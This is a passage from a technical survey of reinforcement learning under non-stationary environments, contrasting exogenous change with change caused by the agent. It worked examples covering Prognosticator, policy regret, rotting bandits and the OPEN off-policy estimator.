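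Prognosticator then fits a curve through the estimates Ĵ₁(π), Ĵ₂(π), … and extends it to forecast the policy's future performance. It adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the forecast, and repeats the process. It only has to model a single series of numbers for each policy, rather than the floor or the weather.

Because the changes are exogenous, the candidate would have faced the same rules as the old policy in each past episode, so the curve shows how the candidate's own performance would have changed. If the old policy had worn the floor smooth, the curve would instead show how the candidate performs on a floor worn by another policy.

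A small example shows how this differs from forgetting. With three past episodes and a straight-line fit, the forecast for the fourth is

Ĵ₄ = −⅔Ĵ₁ + ⅓Ĵ₂ + 4⁄3 Ĵ₃

If policy A would have earned 9, 8 and 7 in the three episodes so far, and policy B would have earned 2, 4 and 6, their forecasts for the next episode are 6 and 8. B is therefore the better choice for that episode, even though it was worse in every earlier one. A method that averages past results cannot prefer B, however heavily it favours recent episodes, because preferring B requires a negative weight on the oldest episode.

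Chandak and colleagues tested the algorithm on three simulated problems: dosing insulin for a diabetic patient whose body changes, recommending items to a user whose interests vary with the seasons, and reaching a moving target. They compared it with a method that learns only from current data and one that weights all past data equally. The performance of both fell quickly as the rate of change increased. Two versions of Prognosticator held up better on the recommendation and target problems. On the insulin problem, importance sampling was so noisy that the basic version did no better than weighting all data equally, and only a version designed to reduce the noise did well. The comparison is fair, but it uses the best results from 2,000 settings tried for each algorithm on each problem, and that much tuning would not be possible on a real patient.

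The 2020 paper's method needs smooth trends, so it would fail if a camera were replaced overnight. It also requires that past actions have no effect on how the environment changes. Chandak's 2023 method for action-dependent change relaxes this requirement. The 2020 paper's opening example, an assistive driving system whose tyres wear out, does not fit the requirement well, because hard braking wears tyres out faster.

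The agent can also forecast the environment and plan for it. *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) predicts the next value of a parameter that fully describes the change and optimises a policy in the predicted environment. This avoids importance sampling, but the agent has to observe the parameter, at least roughly, after every episode.

### Separating out what the agent cannot control

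When the agent can observe the exogenous quantities, it can also treat them separately. *Reinforcement Learning with Exogenous States and Rewards* (Trimponias and Dietterich, 2023) gives the example of a program that manages mobile phone masts. Its reward is minus the number of customers with a poor connection. Storms and sporting events can change this number a lot, so a good adjustment may look bad because it coincided with a football match.

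Trimponias and Dietterich use the factored condition given earlier, with x for the exogenous part of the state and e for the rest, except that the next e may also depend on the next x. They then split the reward into two parts:

R(x, e, a) = R_exo(x) + R_end(x, e, a)

No policy can affect the exogenous state x, such as the weather, so every policy collects the same expected total of R_exo, the part of the reward that depends only on x. The agent can therefore subtract R_exo from its rewards without changing which policy is best. In practice, it fits a regression that predicts the reward from x alone and learns from the residual. It must still observe x, because the best action may depend on it.

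Subtracting the predictable part of the reward can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose two mast settings differ by 1 in average reward, while the weather and the crowds make individual rewards vary with a standard deviation of 10. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.5 takes about 800 trials of each setting. If the subtraction reduces the standard deviation to 1, 8 trials of each are enough. But if x mostly affects the reward in combination with the agent's actions, little of the variation can be subtracted.

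Trimponias and Dietterich tested the idea on simulated problems that mixed exogenous and endogenous variables together. Their algorithms had to find combinations of variables whose next values could be predicted just as well without knowing the action or the rest of the state. On a problem with 25 variables of each kind, agents that learned from the reduced reward needed about 40 policy updates to reach a level of performance that would have taken the same learning algorithm about 132 updates with the full reward. The figure of 132 is a straight-line extrapolation, because the full-reward runs ended before reaching that level, so the threefold gain is approximate. Their slowest method took only 36% more computing time than the baseline for the same number of training steps.

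The algorithms also found 49 exogenous dimensions in a problem that its designers thought had 25. The agent's single action added the same amount to every endogenous variable, so it could push the state in only one direction and had no effect on the other 49. The search was less reliable when the dynamics were nonlinear. In one such problem, two of the three algorithms found fewer than 4 of the 9 exogenous dimensions on average until the experimenters loosened a threshold.

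Maran and colleagues turn the same separation into a guarantee. They assume that the agent already knows how the controllable part works, such as how a taxi moves or how a sale reduces a stock of shares, and has to learn only the exogenous part. Let X and E be the numbers of exogenous and controllable states, and K the number of episodes. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret bounds are:

| Method | Bound on regret |
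|---|---|
| UCBVI, for any MDP | H²√(XEAK) + H³(XE)²A |
| ExAVI, for an MDP with a known controllable part | H²√(XK) + H³X² |

The regret bound barely depends on the number of controllable states or the number of actions. The exogenous process unfolds the same way whatever the agent does, so the agent learns about it without exploring. Any algorithm provably has regret of at least order √(XK) in the worst case, which matches the leading term of the upper bound in X and K but not in the episode length H.

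In a taxi simulation, traffic can block each of three points on a small grid, giving 8 exogenous states. The taxi's position, the passenger's location and the destination give 500 controllable states, and there are 6 actions. The leading term is therefore smaller by a factor of √(500 × 6), or about 55. ExAVI found the best policy within the first few episodes, while UCBVI needed thousands. In an elevator simulation, ExAVI settled at a return of about 350 and UCBVI at about 250.

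Some of this advantage is unrelated to exogeneity, because ExAVI was given a model of how taxis move, while UCBVI had to learn one. Giving both algorithms this model would show more clearly what the separation itself contributes.

### Outside events that fade

Exogenous events can affect the environment long after they occur. A cut in interest rates may affect share prices for months and a flash crash for only hours, and one event can make another more likely. An agent might have to remember every past event to act optimally.

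Ayyagari and Dukkipati (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes under External Temporal Processes*, show when it can safely forget. Let Mₜ limit how much an event at least t steps old can still alter the agent's transition probabilities, and let Nₜ limit how much it can still alter the chances of new events. If both series have finite sums, then for any ε > 0 some policy that looks back only T steps comes within ε of the best possible value. With rewards between 0 and 1, T is long enough if

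Σ Mₜ < ε(1 − γ)²/4 and Σ Nₜ < ε(1 − γ)²/4, summed over all t > T

How far back the agent has to look depends heavily on how quickly an event's influence fades. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5 (5% of the largest possible return), 10 steps are enough if the influence halves at every step (Mₜ = Nₜ = 0.5ᵗ). If it fades as 1/t², the condition requires about 800 steps.

In practice, the best memory length can be even shorter. Ayyagari and Dukkipati simulated a pendulum pushed by random outside events and estimated the value of a fixed policy from 10,000 samples. The error was smallest when they used only the last 2 steps of events. Including older events made estimation harder and added little information.

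The theorem does not cover changes that never fade, such as a permanent new tax on trades. It still applies when an event has permanent consequences, provided they show up in the state. For example, a share price can stay permanently lower after a shock, even once the rules governing price movements have returned to normal.

### Replaying a record

If the agent's actions don't affect the exogenous part, a record of that part can be used to score policies that nobody has run. Suppose a trader has to sell 100 shares over four periods and one day sold 25 in each. If those sales didn't affect the price, the day's recorded prices can also be used to score a policy that sells 50 shares whenever the price is above the opening price and any remaining shares in the last period.

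| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded price | $10.00 | $10.20 | $9.90 | $10.30 | |
| Shares sold by the even policy | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | $1,010 |
| Shares sold by the waiting policy | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | $1,025 |

The waiting policy would have earned $15 more. One day is little evidence, but the trader can repeat the calculation over years of records. Unlike importance sampling, this method needs no weights and works even for actions that the original trader never took. The replayed policy must use only prices up to the current period, or its calculated earnings will be inflated by information that wasn't available at the time.

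Maran and colleagues' algorithm, ExAQ, uses replay during learning. In their trading simulation, the agent holds between 0 and 100 shares and chooses how many to hold next. After each price movement, ExAQ updates its estimates for all 10,201 combinations of current and next holdings, whereas Q-learning, a standard method, updates only one. ExAQ converged within roughly 10 to 100 episodes, while Q-learning was still improving slowly long afterwards. PPO, a widely used deep learning method, reached a similar return, but its learning was unstable.

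The elevator simulation should replay the recorded arrivals at each floor, which are exogenous, rather than the queue lengths, which depend on how soon the elevator comes. If it replayed old queue lengths, the new policy would face delays that the old policy caused. Even a list of everyone who joined a queue would be incomplete, because it would leave out people who found the queue full and took the stairs.

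### When the agent's orders move the price

Replay works for the small trader because selling 100 shares barely affects the price. Suppose that selling n shares in one period lowers the price of each share by n × $0.00001. This costs the small trader at most five cents in total. If the same two policies have to sell 100,000 shares, replaying the prices unchanged gives $1,010,000 for the even policy and $1,025,000 for the waiting policy. But the even policy would lose $25,000 by lowering its own prices, and the waiting policy would lose $50,000 because it sells in larger blocks. They would really earn $985,000 and $975,000, so replay ranks the wrong policy first.

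This effect lasts only as long as the sale. If sales also lower later prices, the prices recorded after a sale are no longer the ones the agent would have faced. Maran and colleagues point to a partial remedy from Almgren and Chriss's work on selling large holdings, which keeps the price exogenous and moves the agent's impact into the reward. For example, if each share sold lowers all later prices by a fixed amount, we can multiply that amount by the number of shares sold so far and subtract the result from the price without the agent. The agent already knows how many shares it has sold from how many remain. If it was trading when the prices were recorded, we must first add back the effect of those earlier sales.

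The remedy requires a reliable formula for the impact, and a formula fitted to small trades may not hold for large ones. Other traders may also notice the heavy selling and sell first. Old records can't show how these traders would respond to the new policy, because none of them had traded against it.

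## Changes caused by the agent's own actions

A large trader with a good formula for its own impact can subtract that impact and still treat the price as exogenous. An agent that doesn't detect the damage it causes cannot make this correction, and a method designed for exogenous change may lead it to do more damage. Chandak and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy robot that does one job a day, either walking or running. Walking earns a reward of 8. Running is quicker and earns 10, but it wears out the motors, which lowers later returns from both walking and running. They don't specify the amount of wear, so this section assumes that each run cuts all later returns by 1% and that the robot works for 100 days.

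### Walking or running

After n runs, walking earns 8 × 0.99ⁿ and running earns 10 × 0.99ⁿ. A robot that always walks earns 800 in total. A robot that always runs earns

10 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹⁹) = 1,000 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 634

From day 24 on, the agent earns less by running than it would have by walking with fresh motors. On day 100 it earns only 3.70.

The best plan combines the two. Let V be the most that a robot with fresh motors could earn over the days after today. If it walks today, its total is 8 + V. If it runs, its total is 10 + 0.99V. Running is therefore better only if

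10 + 0.99V > 8 + V, or V < 200

A run gains 2 now but reduces all future gains by 1%. Existing wear shrinks both totals by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the choice.

We can work backwards from the last day, when the robot should run because it has no future earnings to lose. If k days remain after today and the robot will run on all of them, V is 1,000 × (1 − 0.99ᵏ). This is about 198 for k = 22 and 206 for k = 23, so the robot should walk for the first 77 days and run for the last 23. It earns 616 by walking and about 206 by running, for a total of about 822.

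Causing damage is sometimes worthwhile. If each run cut later returns by only 0.1%, the threshold would be 2,000, which is more than the robot could earn in 100 days. It should then run every day, earning about 952 in total. A longer working life favors walking. Over 1,000 days with 1% wear, always running earns less than 1,000, while always walking earns 8,000.

Suppose the robot uses a method that tracks whichever action is currently better. After 49 runs, its reward is about 6.1 for running and 4.9 for walking. Running gives 25% more reward at every level of wear, so the robot runs every day and keeps adding to the damage. Faster tracking would not help, because the robot already correctly identifies which action gives more reward today. Extrapolating each action's past rewards would not help either. Walking's rewards have also been falling, but only because the robot has been running.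 The robot needs to estimate how they would change if it walked, which is hard to do from logged data.

### Counting the environment's response

Theorists often judge a learner by its *external regret*, which we'll call ordinary regret. It measures how much more the learner would have earned with the best single action, given the days that actually occurred. Let xₜ be the action on day t and let rₜ be the reward, which may depend on every action so far. Then

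ordinary regret = max over y of Σ [rₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y) − rₜ(x₁, …, xₜ)]

The alternative action y replaces only the current action, not the earlier ones. For the robot that always runs, this means comparing running and walking on motors that running has already worn out. Running is better in every comparison, so the robot has no ordinary regret. It has no dynamic regret either, because each day it took the best action for that day's conditions.

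*Policy regret* replaces the past as well:

policy regret = max over y of Σ [rₜ(y, …, y) − rₜ(x₁, …, xₜ)]

This measure uses a comparison with a robot that had used y from the first day, so its motors are in the condition y would have left them in. The table compares the two measures.

| Plan | Total earned | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always run | 634 | 0 | 166 |
| Always walk | 800 | 200 | 0 |
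| Walk for 77 days, then run for 23 | 822 | 154 | −22 |

Ordinary regret makes the worst plan look best because it penalises the walking robot for not earning 10 a day, even though no robot could run for 100 days without its motors wearing down.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed policy regret because the baseline in ordinary regret describes an impossible situation, in which the environment reacts to the learner's real actions while the learner takes different ones. A learner could exploit this baseline by forever repeating an action that makes every option worthless on the next round. Its regret would then stop growing, because the alternatives would do just as badly.

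*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) shows that it can be impossible for an agent to have both low ordinary regret and low policy regret. The robot is an example, because it can never earn more than 1,000 by running, however long it works. To earn about as much as a walking robot over many years, it must earn nearly everything by walking, and each day of walking adds a quarter of that day's earnings to its ordinary regret. The paper finds no such conflict when the environment is another player pursuing its own interests.

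Policy regret also depends on the alternatives considered. *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (Malik, Li and Singh, 2022) distinguishes regret against the best constant action from regret against the best sequence of actions. Always running falls 166 short of the best constant action and 188 short of the best sequence. The gap between the two measures can be much larger. Suppose a listener enjoys either of two songs, but never the same one twice in a row. Alternating the songs pleases the listener every time, but a player that always repeats one song pleases the listener only once. That player still has no policy regret against constant actions, because repeating the other song would have been just as bad.

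### What a learner can guarantee

In this literature, whatever sets the rewards is called the *adversary*, even if it is an inanimate object such as a motor. If the adversary is *oblivious*, each reward depends only on the current action and the time. Frost is an example, since the agent's earlier actions don't affect it. If the adversary is *adaptive*, rewards can also depend on earlier actions. Ordinary regret and policy regret are the same when the adversary is oblivious.

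Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive adversary. Sublinear means that the average shortfall per round shrinks to zero over time. In the proof, the adversary picks an action y that the learner chooses first with some probability p above zero. Every later round then gives a reward of 0 if the first action was y, and 1 otherwise. The learner falls short by about p per round on average, compared with always playing any other action. With two actions, one of them must have p of at least one half. Ordinary regret is zero throughout, because all actions give the same reward in any given round.

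This trap is artificial, but a robot that doesn't know whether running causes wear faces a milder version. If running is harmless, a robot that never runs earns 2 less reward per day than it could. If each run causes 1% wear, a robot that runs once and otherwise walks earns 0.08 less per day for the rest of its working life. The robot can only find out which is true by running, so it can't rule out a loss that grows in proportion to time.

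Guarantees become possible if past actions affect rewards for only a limited time. An adversary has memory m if each reward depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. Suppose that running heats the motors without wearing them out, and that the heat disappears after three days. Then m is 3, and a week of bad actions affects rewards for only three more days.

Arora and colleagues take advantage of this by dividing the T rounds into batches of τ rounds, with τ greater than m. An ordinary learning algorithm chooses one action for each batch, repeats it throughout, and receives only the average reward at the end. In a 30-day batch of running, the rewards on the first three days still depend on what the robot did before. From the fourth day on, they are the same as if it had always run, so the batch average is close to the quantity used in policy regret.

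If the original algorithm has ordinary regret R(J) over J rounds, the batched version has policy regret of at most

τ · R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

The first term reflects that each mistake by the algorithm now lasts τ rounds. The second accounts for m unrepresentative rounds at the start of each batch, and the third covers an incomplete batch at the end. If R(J) is about √J, the first term is √(Tτ). Longer batches increase this term and reduce the second. The two are equal when τ is about T^(1/3), which makes the total of order T^(2/3). For example, if there are a million rounds and the memory is one round, then, ignoring constants, the batches should last 100 rounds. Each of the two main terms is then about 10,000, or 1% of the rounds.

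Arora and colleagues didn't know whether any method could beat this rate. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) studied the question with losses that could drift without a fixed limit. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) then proved that T^(2/3) is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors, even for losses between 0 and 1. The environment in this proof needs a memory of only one round, because it uses the past only to add a loss whenever the learner changes its action.

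In one bandit problem, the losses of all actions rise and fall together, but one action is always better by a small gap ε. A learner that sees only its own loss cannot tell whether a low loss comes from a good action or a good period. It has to switch actions to compare them, and every switch adds 1 to its loss. Finding the better action takes roughly 1/ε² switches, while failing to find it adds about εT to the loss over T rounds. When ε is T^(−1/3), both are about T^(2/3), so the learner loses about that much either way. If it could see the losses of all actions in each round, its regret would grow only as √T.

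Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, has now settled the exact rate for this problem, up to a constant factor. With K actions and T much larger than K, it is

K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) / (log(T/K))^(2/3)

Playing one action throughout each batch is therefore slightly wasteful. Gan's algorithm switches at random times within a batch and gives more weight to losses observed near a switch, which are the most informative because the shared rise and fall has had little time to distort the comparison. For two actions and a million rounds, the logarithmic factor is about 5.6, though the unknown constants could offset some of that gain.

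### From single choices to sequential games

A robot usually follows a policy over many steps, and other players may respond to that policy. In *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) extend policy regret to these games and find that limiting the opponent to a short memory is no longer enough for efficient learning. If how the opponent responds can change arbitrarily between episodes, the number of episodes needed to learn can grow exponentially with episode length.

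Learning can still be infeasible even if the opponent always responds to a given policy in the same way. The opponent might respond completely differently to each policy, so the learner may have to try them all. With 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps per episode, there are about 10³⁰ deterministic policies. Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore also require the opponent to respond similarly to similar policies. The learner can then generalise from the policies it has tried, and its policy regret grows as √T. This is slower than T^(2/3) because the opponent's response rule stays fixed and old observations remain useful.

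*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) obtains the same √T rate when the players see only part of the state, with a matching lower bound. The guarantee assumes that the learner's observations reveal enough about the hidden state. It also extends to opponents whose memory is unbounded but fades geometrically. The algorithm again keeps each policy for a period, but the maximum length of the period doubles each time. If none ends early, a million episodes need only about 20 periods, so the opponent's memory of earlier policies adds little regret. The algorithm abandons a policy as soon as the data contradict the model used to choose it, and Arora shows that the guarantee depends on this test.

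### Rested and restless bandits

The simplest formal contrast between exogenous and agent-induced change comes from bandits, which have no state. An option is *restless* if its expected reward depends on the time t, and *rested* if it depends on N, the number of times the agent has already chosen it:

restless: μ(t)  rested: μ(N)

A news story is a restless arm because it goes stale whether or not a website shows it. A song that bores a listener a little more with each play is a rested arm, because its value changes only when it is played.

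In *Rotting Bandits*, Levine, Crammer and Mannor (2017) studied rested options whose rewards decay with use, motivated partly by online advertising and crowdsourcing. They found that leading algorithms for restless bandits do poorly on these options. One likely reason is that the algorithms discard results after a certain time, even though a rested option doesn't change while it is unused.

If rewards never rise and the agent knows them all in advance, always choosing the option with the highest current reward is optimal for both restless and rested options. With restless options, the agent's choices don't affect later rewards. With rested options, the agent collects the highest rewards first, and any reward it leaves is still available later. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (Seznec, Menard and colleagues, 2020) shows that a learner can perform nearly as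 well as this strategy in either case without knowing which one it faces.

For every possible h, the RAW-UCB algorithm averages each option's last h rewards and adds a margin for noise that shrinks as h grows. Because rewards never rise, each of these sums is very likely an upper limit on the option's next expected reward. The algorithm takes the lowest limit for each option and chooses the option whose limit is highest. Suppose an option gave a reward of 0.8 on each of its first 90 uses and 0.3 on each of the last 10, with a margin of 1/√h. All 100 rewards give a limit of 0.85, while the last 10 give 0.62, so the algorithm uses 0.62. The calculation is the same whether time or use caused the fall.

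RAW-UCB's regret under restless decay is of order (VKT²)^(1/3) up to logarithmic factors, where V is the total variation budget, K is the number of options and T is the number of rounds. No algorithm can improve on these exponents in the worst case, and RAW-UCB achieves them without knowing V. It also comes close to the best possible rate for rested decay. Seznec and colleagues measure regret against the best sequence of choices, which is a harder standard than the best constant action.

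The algorithm fails when both kinds of decay occur together. Suppose a recommender has 100 slots to fill. A news story earns 0.5 per showing in the first 50 slots and nothing afterwards. A song earns 1 per play, but the listener may tire of it completely after 50 plays. If the listener will tire, the recommender should show the story for the first 50 slots and then play the song, for a total of 75. If the listener won't tire, it should play the song throughout and earn 100.

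The recommender cannot distinguish the two kinds of listener during the first 50 slots. If it shows the story r times in that time, it loses r/2 with the listener who never tires and at least 25 − r/2 with the one who does, so one of these losses is at least 12.5. Seznec and colleagues prove more generally that any learner can lose about T/8 when the two kinds of decay occur together. Their proof assumes no noise, so better statistics would not help.

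Many real actions also affect options that the agent did not choose. *Bridging Rested and Restless Bandits with Graph-Triggering* (Genalti, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) represents this with a graph in which choosing one option also ages every option linked to it. With no links, the bandit is rested. If every option is linked to every other, each choice ages them all, so their age equals the elapsed time and the bandit is restless. RAW-UCB still works well if the options form separate groups, with every option linked to all others in its group. For arbitrary graphs, even computing the best plan with full knowledge is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known, and no learner can guarantee sublinear regret when rewards decay. The walking robot does not quite fit this framework because running ages both options and walking ages neither, while the framework assumes that links work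 in both directions and that each option ages with its own use.

### Improving the environment

An agent that can damage its environment can often improve it too. Suppose the robot can spend a day on maintenance, which earns no reward but fully restores its motors. The best plan is then to run on 94 days, never walk, and space six maintenance days evenly among the running days. This earns about 884, compared with 822 without maintenance. A method that compares only today's rewards would never choose this plan, because maintenance earns no reward that day.

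Agents can also change the tasks they learn from. Khetarpal and colleagues describe agent-induced change as the basis of research on *intrinsic curiosity*, in which agents seek out experience for its own sake, and on agents that design their own curriculum. Some agents set their own goals, generate practice environments or create their own opponents. In the latent-variable form, such an agent helps choose the next z, the hidden variable that fixes the rules. A warehouse robot, for example, might practise in wide aisles before narrow ones.

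The bandit version of such an investment is an option whose reward grows with use. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives nothing at first and gains 0.02 with each use until it reaches 1. Over 100 rounds, the steady option yields a total of 50 and the improving one 74.5. Over 40 rounds, the steady option yields 20 and the improving one 15.6. For rested options with non-decreasing rewards and diminishing gains, the best plan is to choose one option and stay with it, even if its initial reward is the lowest.

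An agent that doesn't know these rewards in advance can't tell an option that will improve from one that never will. *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2025) notes that linear regret is unavoidable in the worst case. With k options, a deterministic algorithm can guarantee only about 1/k of the best possible total. Random choices help, but no algorithm can guarantee more than about 1/√k, or roughly a tenth with 100 options. Genalti and colleagues assume that each use of an option raises its reward by no more than the previous use did, so an agent can limit its estimate of future gains. If the tenth attempt improved an option's reward by 0.01, the next 20 attempts can add at most 0.2. Even with this assumption, they guarantee sublinear regret only when the gains shrink quickly enough.

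## Telling the two kinds of change apart in data

Suppose the robot that can walk or run has run every day for 50 days, and its daily reward has fallen by 1% a day, from 10 to about 6.1. Running may have worn out the motors, or the battery may be ageing at a rate that doesn't depend on what the robot does. Walking would stop the decline if running caused it, but if the battery caused it, walking would earn the robot a fifth less reward each day than running, without slowing the decline.

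### One history, two explanations

Let a be the share of performance that the robot loses each day whatever it does, and b the additional share it loses for each day it runs. Small losses roughly add up, so a robot that runs every day loses a + b per day. The log fixes this sum at 1%, but every split from a = 1% and b = 0 to a = 0 and b = 1% fits equally well. Another year of daily running would make the estimate of the sum more precise but leave the split as uncertain as before.

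If rewards had no noise, one day of walking would show whether running or the battery causes the decline. Suppose the robot runs on days 1 and 2, walks on day 3 and runs again on day 4. On day 3 it earns 7.84 under either explanation. On day 4 it earns 9.80 if running is the cause, because walking added no wear, and 9.70 if the battery is. Noise could easily hide a gap of 0.10, but the gap grows the longer the robot walks, reaching nearly 10% after ten days.

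The robot also has to choose its walking days independently of any outside cause. If it walks only on cold days, and cold also harms the battery, we can't tell whether the cold or the walking caused a drop in performance.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove a version of this for predictions that affect the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let x be the applicant's debt, ŷ the bank's prediction and y the outcome, with

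y = αx + βŷ

If the bank always predicts ŷ = ξx, then y = (α + βξ)x. The data determine only the sum α + βξ, not how much of the default risk comes from the debt and how much from the prediction. The same problem arises whenever the prediction is a fixed function of the recorded features, unless some further structure separates the two effects.

Randomly varying the predictions is the most direct way to separate the two kinds of change, but a bank would have to set interest rates partly by chance. The shape of the prediction rule can also help. If the bank predicts ŷ = γx² + ξx and debt itself has only a linear effect, any curve in the outcomes must come from the prediction. If the bank only accepts or rejects people, an analyst can compare applicants just above and just below the cutoff, who are otherwise nearly alike. If a robot runs whenever the temperature is below −5°C, the analyst can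 compare days at −4.9°C and −5.1°C in the same way. Without randomness, the answer depends on an assumption about how the outside cause works.

In every case, someone must have recorded the predictions. *Anticipating Performativity* tested the effect of giving a model the old predictions as an extra input, using outcomes simulated from US census data. The extra input made the model's forecasts robust to a change in the prediction rule when any one of these conditions held, but made forecasts under the new rule worse when none did.

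### Correcting a log twice

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a policy would perform, using data that another policy collected. Prognosticator does this for exogenous change, but when the change is agent-induced, the method extends a trend that the old policy helped to cause. Chandak and colleagues designed OPEN, the method for action-dependent change, to correct for this.

OPEN uses the chain of episodes described earlier, in which what the agent does in one episode may affect the rules of the next. Jᵢ(π) is the expected return of policy π under the rules of episode i. OPEN's central assumption is that π's performance in the next episode depends, in a fixed way, only on its performance in the current episode and the policy the agent actually follows in the current episode. For example, if walking would earn 6 today, then tomorrow it would earn 6 if the robot walks today and 5.94 if the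 robot runs today, regardless of how the motors reached their present condition.

The first step is the importance sampling described earlier, which gives an estimate Ĵᵢ(π) for each past episode. It requires that the old policy had some chance of taking every action that π might take, so a log that contains only running cannot be used to evaluate walking.

Now suppose the robot chose between walking and running by a fair coin toss each day, and each run causes 1% wear. Both actions lose 0.5% of their reward per day on average, since the robot ran half the time. Extending this trend would overestimate the future reward of always running and underestimate that of always walking. To predict the reward of always walking, we need to measure how walking's reward changes after a day of walking.

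OPEN obtains this by using the importance weight a second time. As before, β is the old policy, and ρᵢ is the product of the ratios π(a|s)/β(a|s) over episode i. Chandak and colleagues prove that

E_π[Jᵢ₊₁(π) | Jᵢ(π)] = E_β[ρᵢ · Ĵᵢ₊₁(π)]

where the right-hand side averages over what β might do from the rules of episode i. The estimate Ĵᵢ₊₁(π) corrects for the actions in the next episode, and ρᵢ corrects for the actions that led to that episode's rules. For a policy that always walks, ρᵢ is 2 after a day of walking and 0 after a day of running. With fresh motors, walking would earn 8 tomorrow if the robot walks today and 7.92 if it runs. The plain average is 7.96, while the weighted average is (2 × 8 + 0 × 7.92)/2 = 8, which is correct.

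This small correction reverses the ranking over 100 days, starting from fresh motors:

| Policy | Daily change without the second weight | Forecast total | Daily change with the second weight | Forecast total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always run | −0.5% | 788 | −1% | 634 |
| Always walk | −0.5% | 631 | 0 | 800 |

The totals with the second weight match those the robot would really earn.

### Dealing with noise

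To forecast many episodes ahead, OPEN has to learn a rule that predicts the next episode's performance from the current one's. In the simplest case, the rule is multiplication by a single number θ, so Jᵢ₊₁ ≈ θJᵢ. Ordinary regression can estimate θ when the noise is only in the quantity being predicted. Here the input is noisy too, because OPEN has only an estimate Ĵᵢ of the true Jᵢ.

Suppose a policy's true performance stays close to 8, so θ is about 1, and random rewards make the estimates vary with a standard deviation of 4. Ordinary regression then gives about

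8² / (8² + 4²) = 0.8

In the forecast, a stable policy would lose almost 90% of its performance within ten episodes. Chandak and colleagues show that more data doesn't remove this bias.

Their solution is an *instrumental variable*, a quantity that is related to the true input but not to its noise. They use the estimate from the previous episode, Ĵᵢ₋₁. OPEN first predicts Ĵᵢ from Ĵᵢ₋₁ and then uses this smoother prediction as the input. In the linear case, the result is

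θ = Σ Ĵᵢ₋₁ · ρᵢĴᵢ₊₁ / Σ Ĵᵢ₋₁ · Ĵᵢ

Each product combines estimates from different episodes, so their noise averages out instead of adding 4² to the denominator. In the example, the numerator and denominator both average about 64, so the estimate of θ is close to 1. Chandak and colleagues prove that this estimate converges to the true value for linear rules if successive estimates are correlated.

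The importance weights can also let a few episodes dominate the regression. In one of the experiments below, a car chooses among three actions up to 30 times per episode, and the old policy acts at random half the time. A single ratio can be as large as 1.5, so the product for an episode can reach about 190,000. OPEN therefore weights the squared errors instead of the returns, and divides each weight by the sum of all the weights so that it lies between 0 and 1. The estimate still converges to the true value in the linear case, with less variance.

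The full algorithm also conditions on many past episodes, since one may not be enough. For example, if performance rises and falls in a regular wave, it passes through the same value on the way up and on the way down, and only earlier values show which way it is moving.

### Testing OPEN

Chandak and colleagues compared OPEN with three other methods in four simulations. Two averaged past data as if nothing had changed, one using all of it and the other only the latest 400 episodes. The third was a version of Prognosticator, which assumes exogenous change. Each method received 2,000 episodes of data from an old policy and forecast the performance of a new policy over the next 200. To find the new policy's actual performance, they copied the simulated environment after the 2,000 episodes and averaged 30 possible futures under that policy. They ran 30 trials for each method at each speed of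 change.

The first simulation was the walking and running robot. The robot mostly walked under the old policy and would mostly run under the new one, so the new policy's estimated performance declined slowly in the log but would decline faster once the robot adopted it. In the run that Chandak and colleagues trace step by step, OPEN correctly forecast the faster decline, which could not have been predicted from the past trend alone.

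In the second simulation, a car had to climb a hill, and its engine lost power in proportion to how fast it had driven. The third used a simulator of type 1 diabetes in which the patient's body switched between two conditions regardless of treatment. The fourth involved four air ambulances serving 34 zones in a conflict region. Outside causes made the rate of urgent calls rise and fall, while each ambulance became slower the more often the dispatcher used it, so the change was hybrid.

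The method that ignored change became more biased as the change sped up. Prognosticator followed the trends better but still did worse than OPEN in the simulations with agent-induced or hybrid change. OPEN also did better in the diabetes simulation, although all the change there was exogenous and the second weight was unnecessary. Chandak and colleagues attribute this to Prognosticator's curves, which fit poorly with too few terms and extrapolate badly with too many. Some of OPEN's advantage in the other simulations may therefore come from better forecasting rather than from the second weight. The fairest comparison would be between OPEN and a version of it without that weight.

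Averaging all the data usually worked best when nothing changed. When the rules changed quickly, OPEN's forecasts sometimes varied so much that its squared error was high despite its low bias. OPEN also gives a single forecast without a confidence interval, and Chandak and colleagues say it would be irresponsible to use it unmodified where safety is at stake.

Other failures come from the central assumption. A motor may deteriorate for months without affecting performance and then break, so past performance can't be used to predict the failure. Delayed responses are also difficult, because if today's rules depend on the actions of the last ten days, OPEN needs a weight for each of those days. In the coin-toss log, only one ten-day stretch in 1,024 consists entirely of walking, and it would have a weight of 1,024.

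### When the cause doesn't matter

If the new policy is the same as the old one, every ratio π(a|s)/β(a|s) equals 1, both corrections disappear, and OPEN no longer distinguishes exogenous from agent-induced change. For the robot that ran for 50 days, forecasting performance under the same policy doesn't require knowing whether the motors or the battery caused the decline, because both causes will continue as before. The cause matters only when considering a different policy. A company could therefore forecast its current system accurately for years without being able to predict how a replacement would perform.

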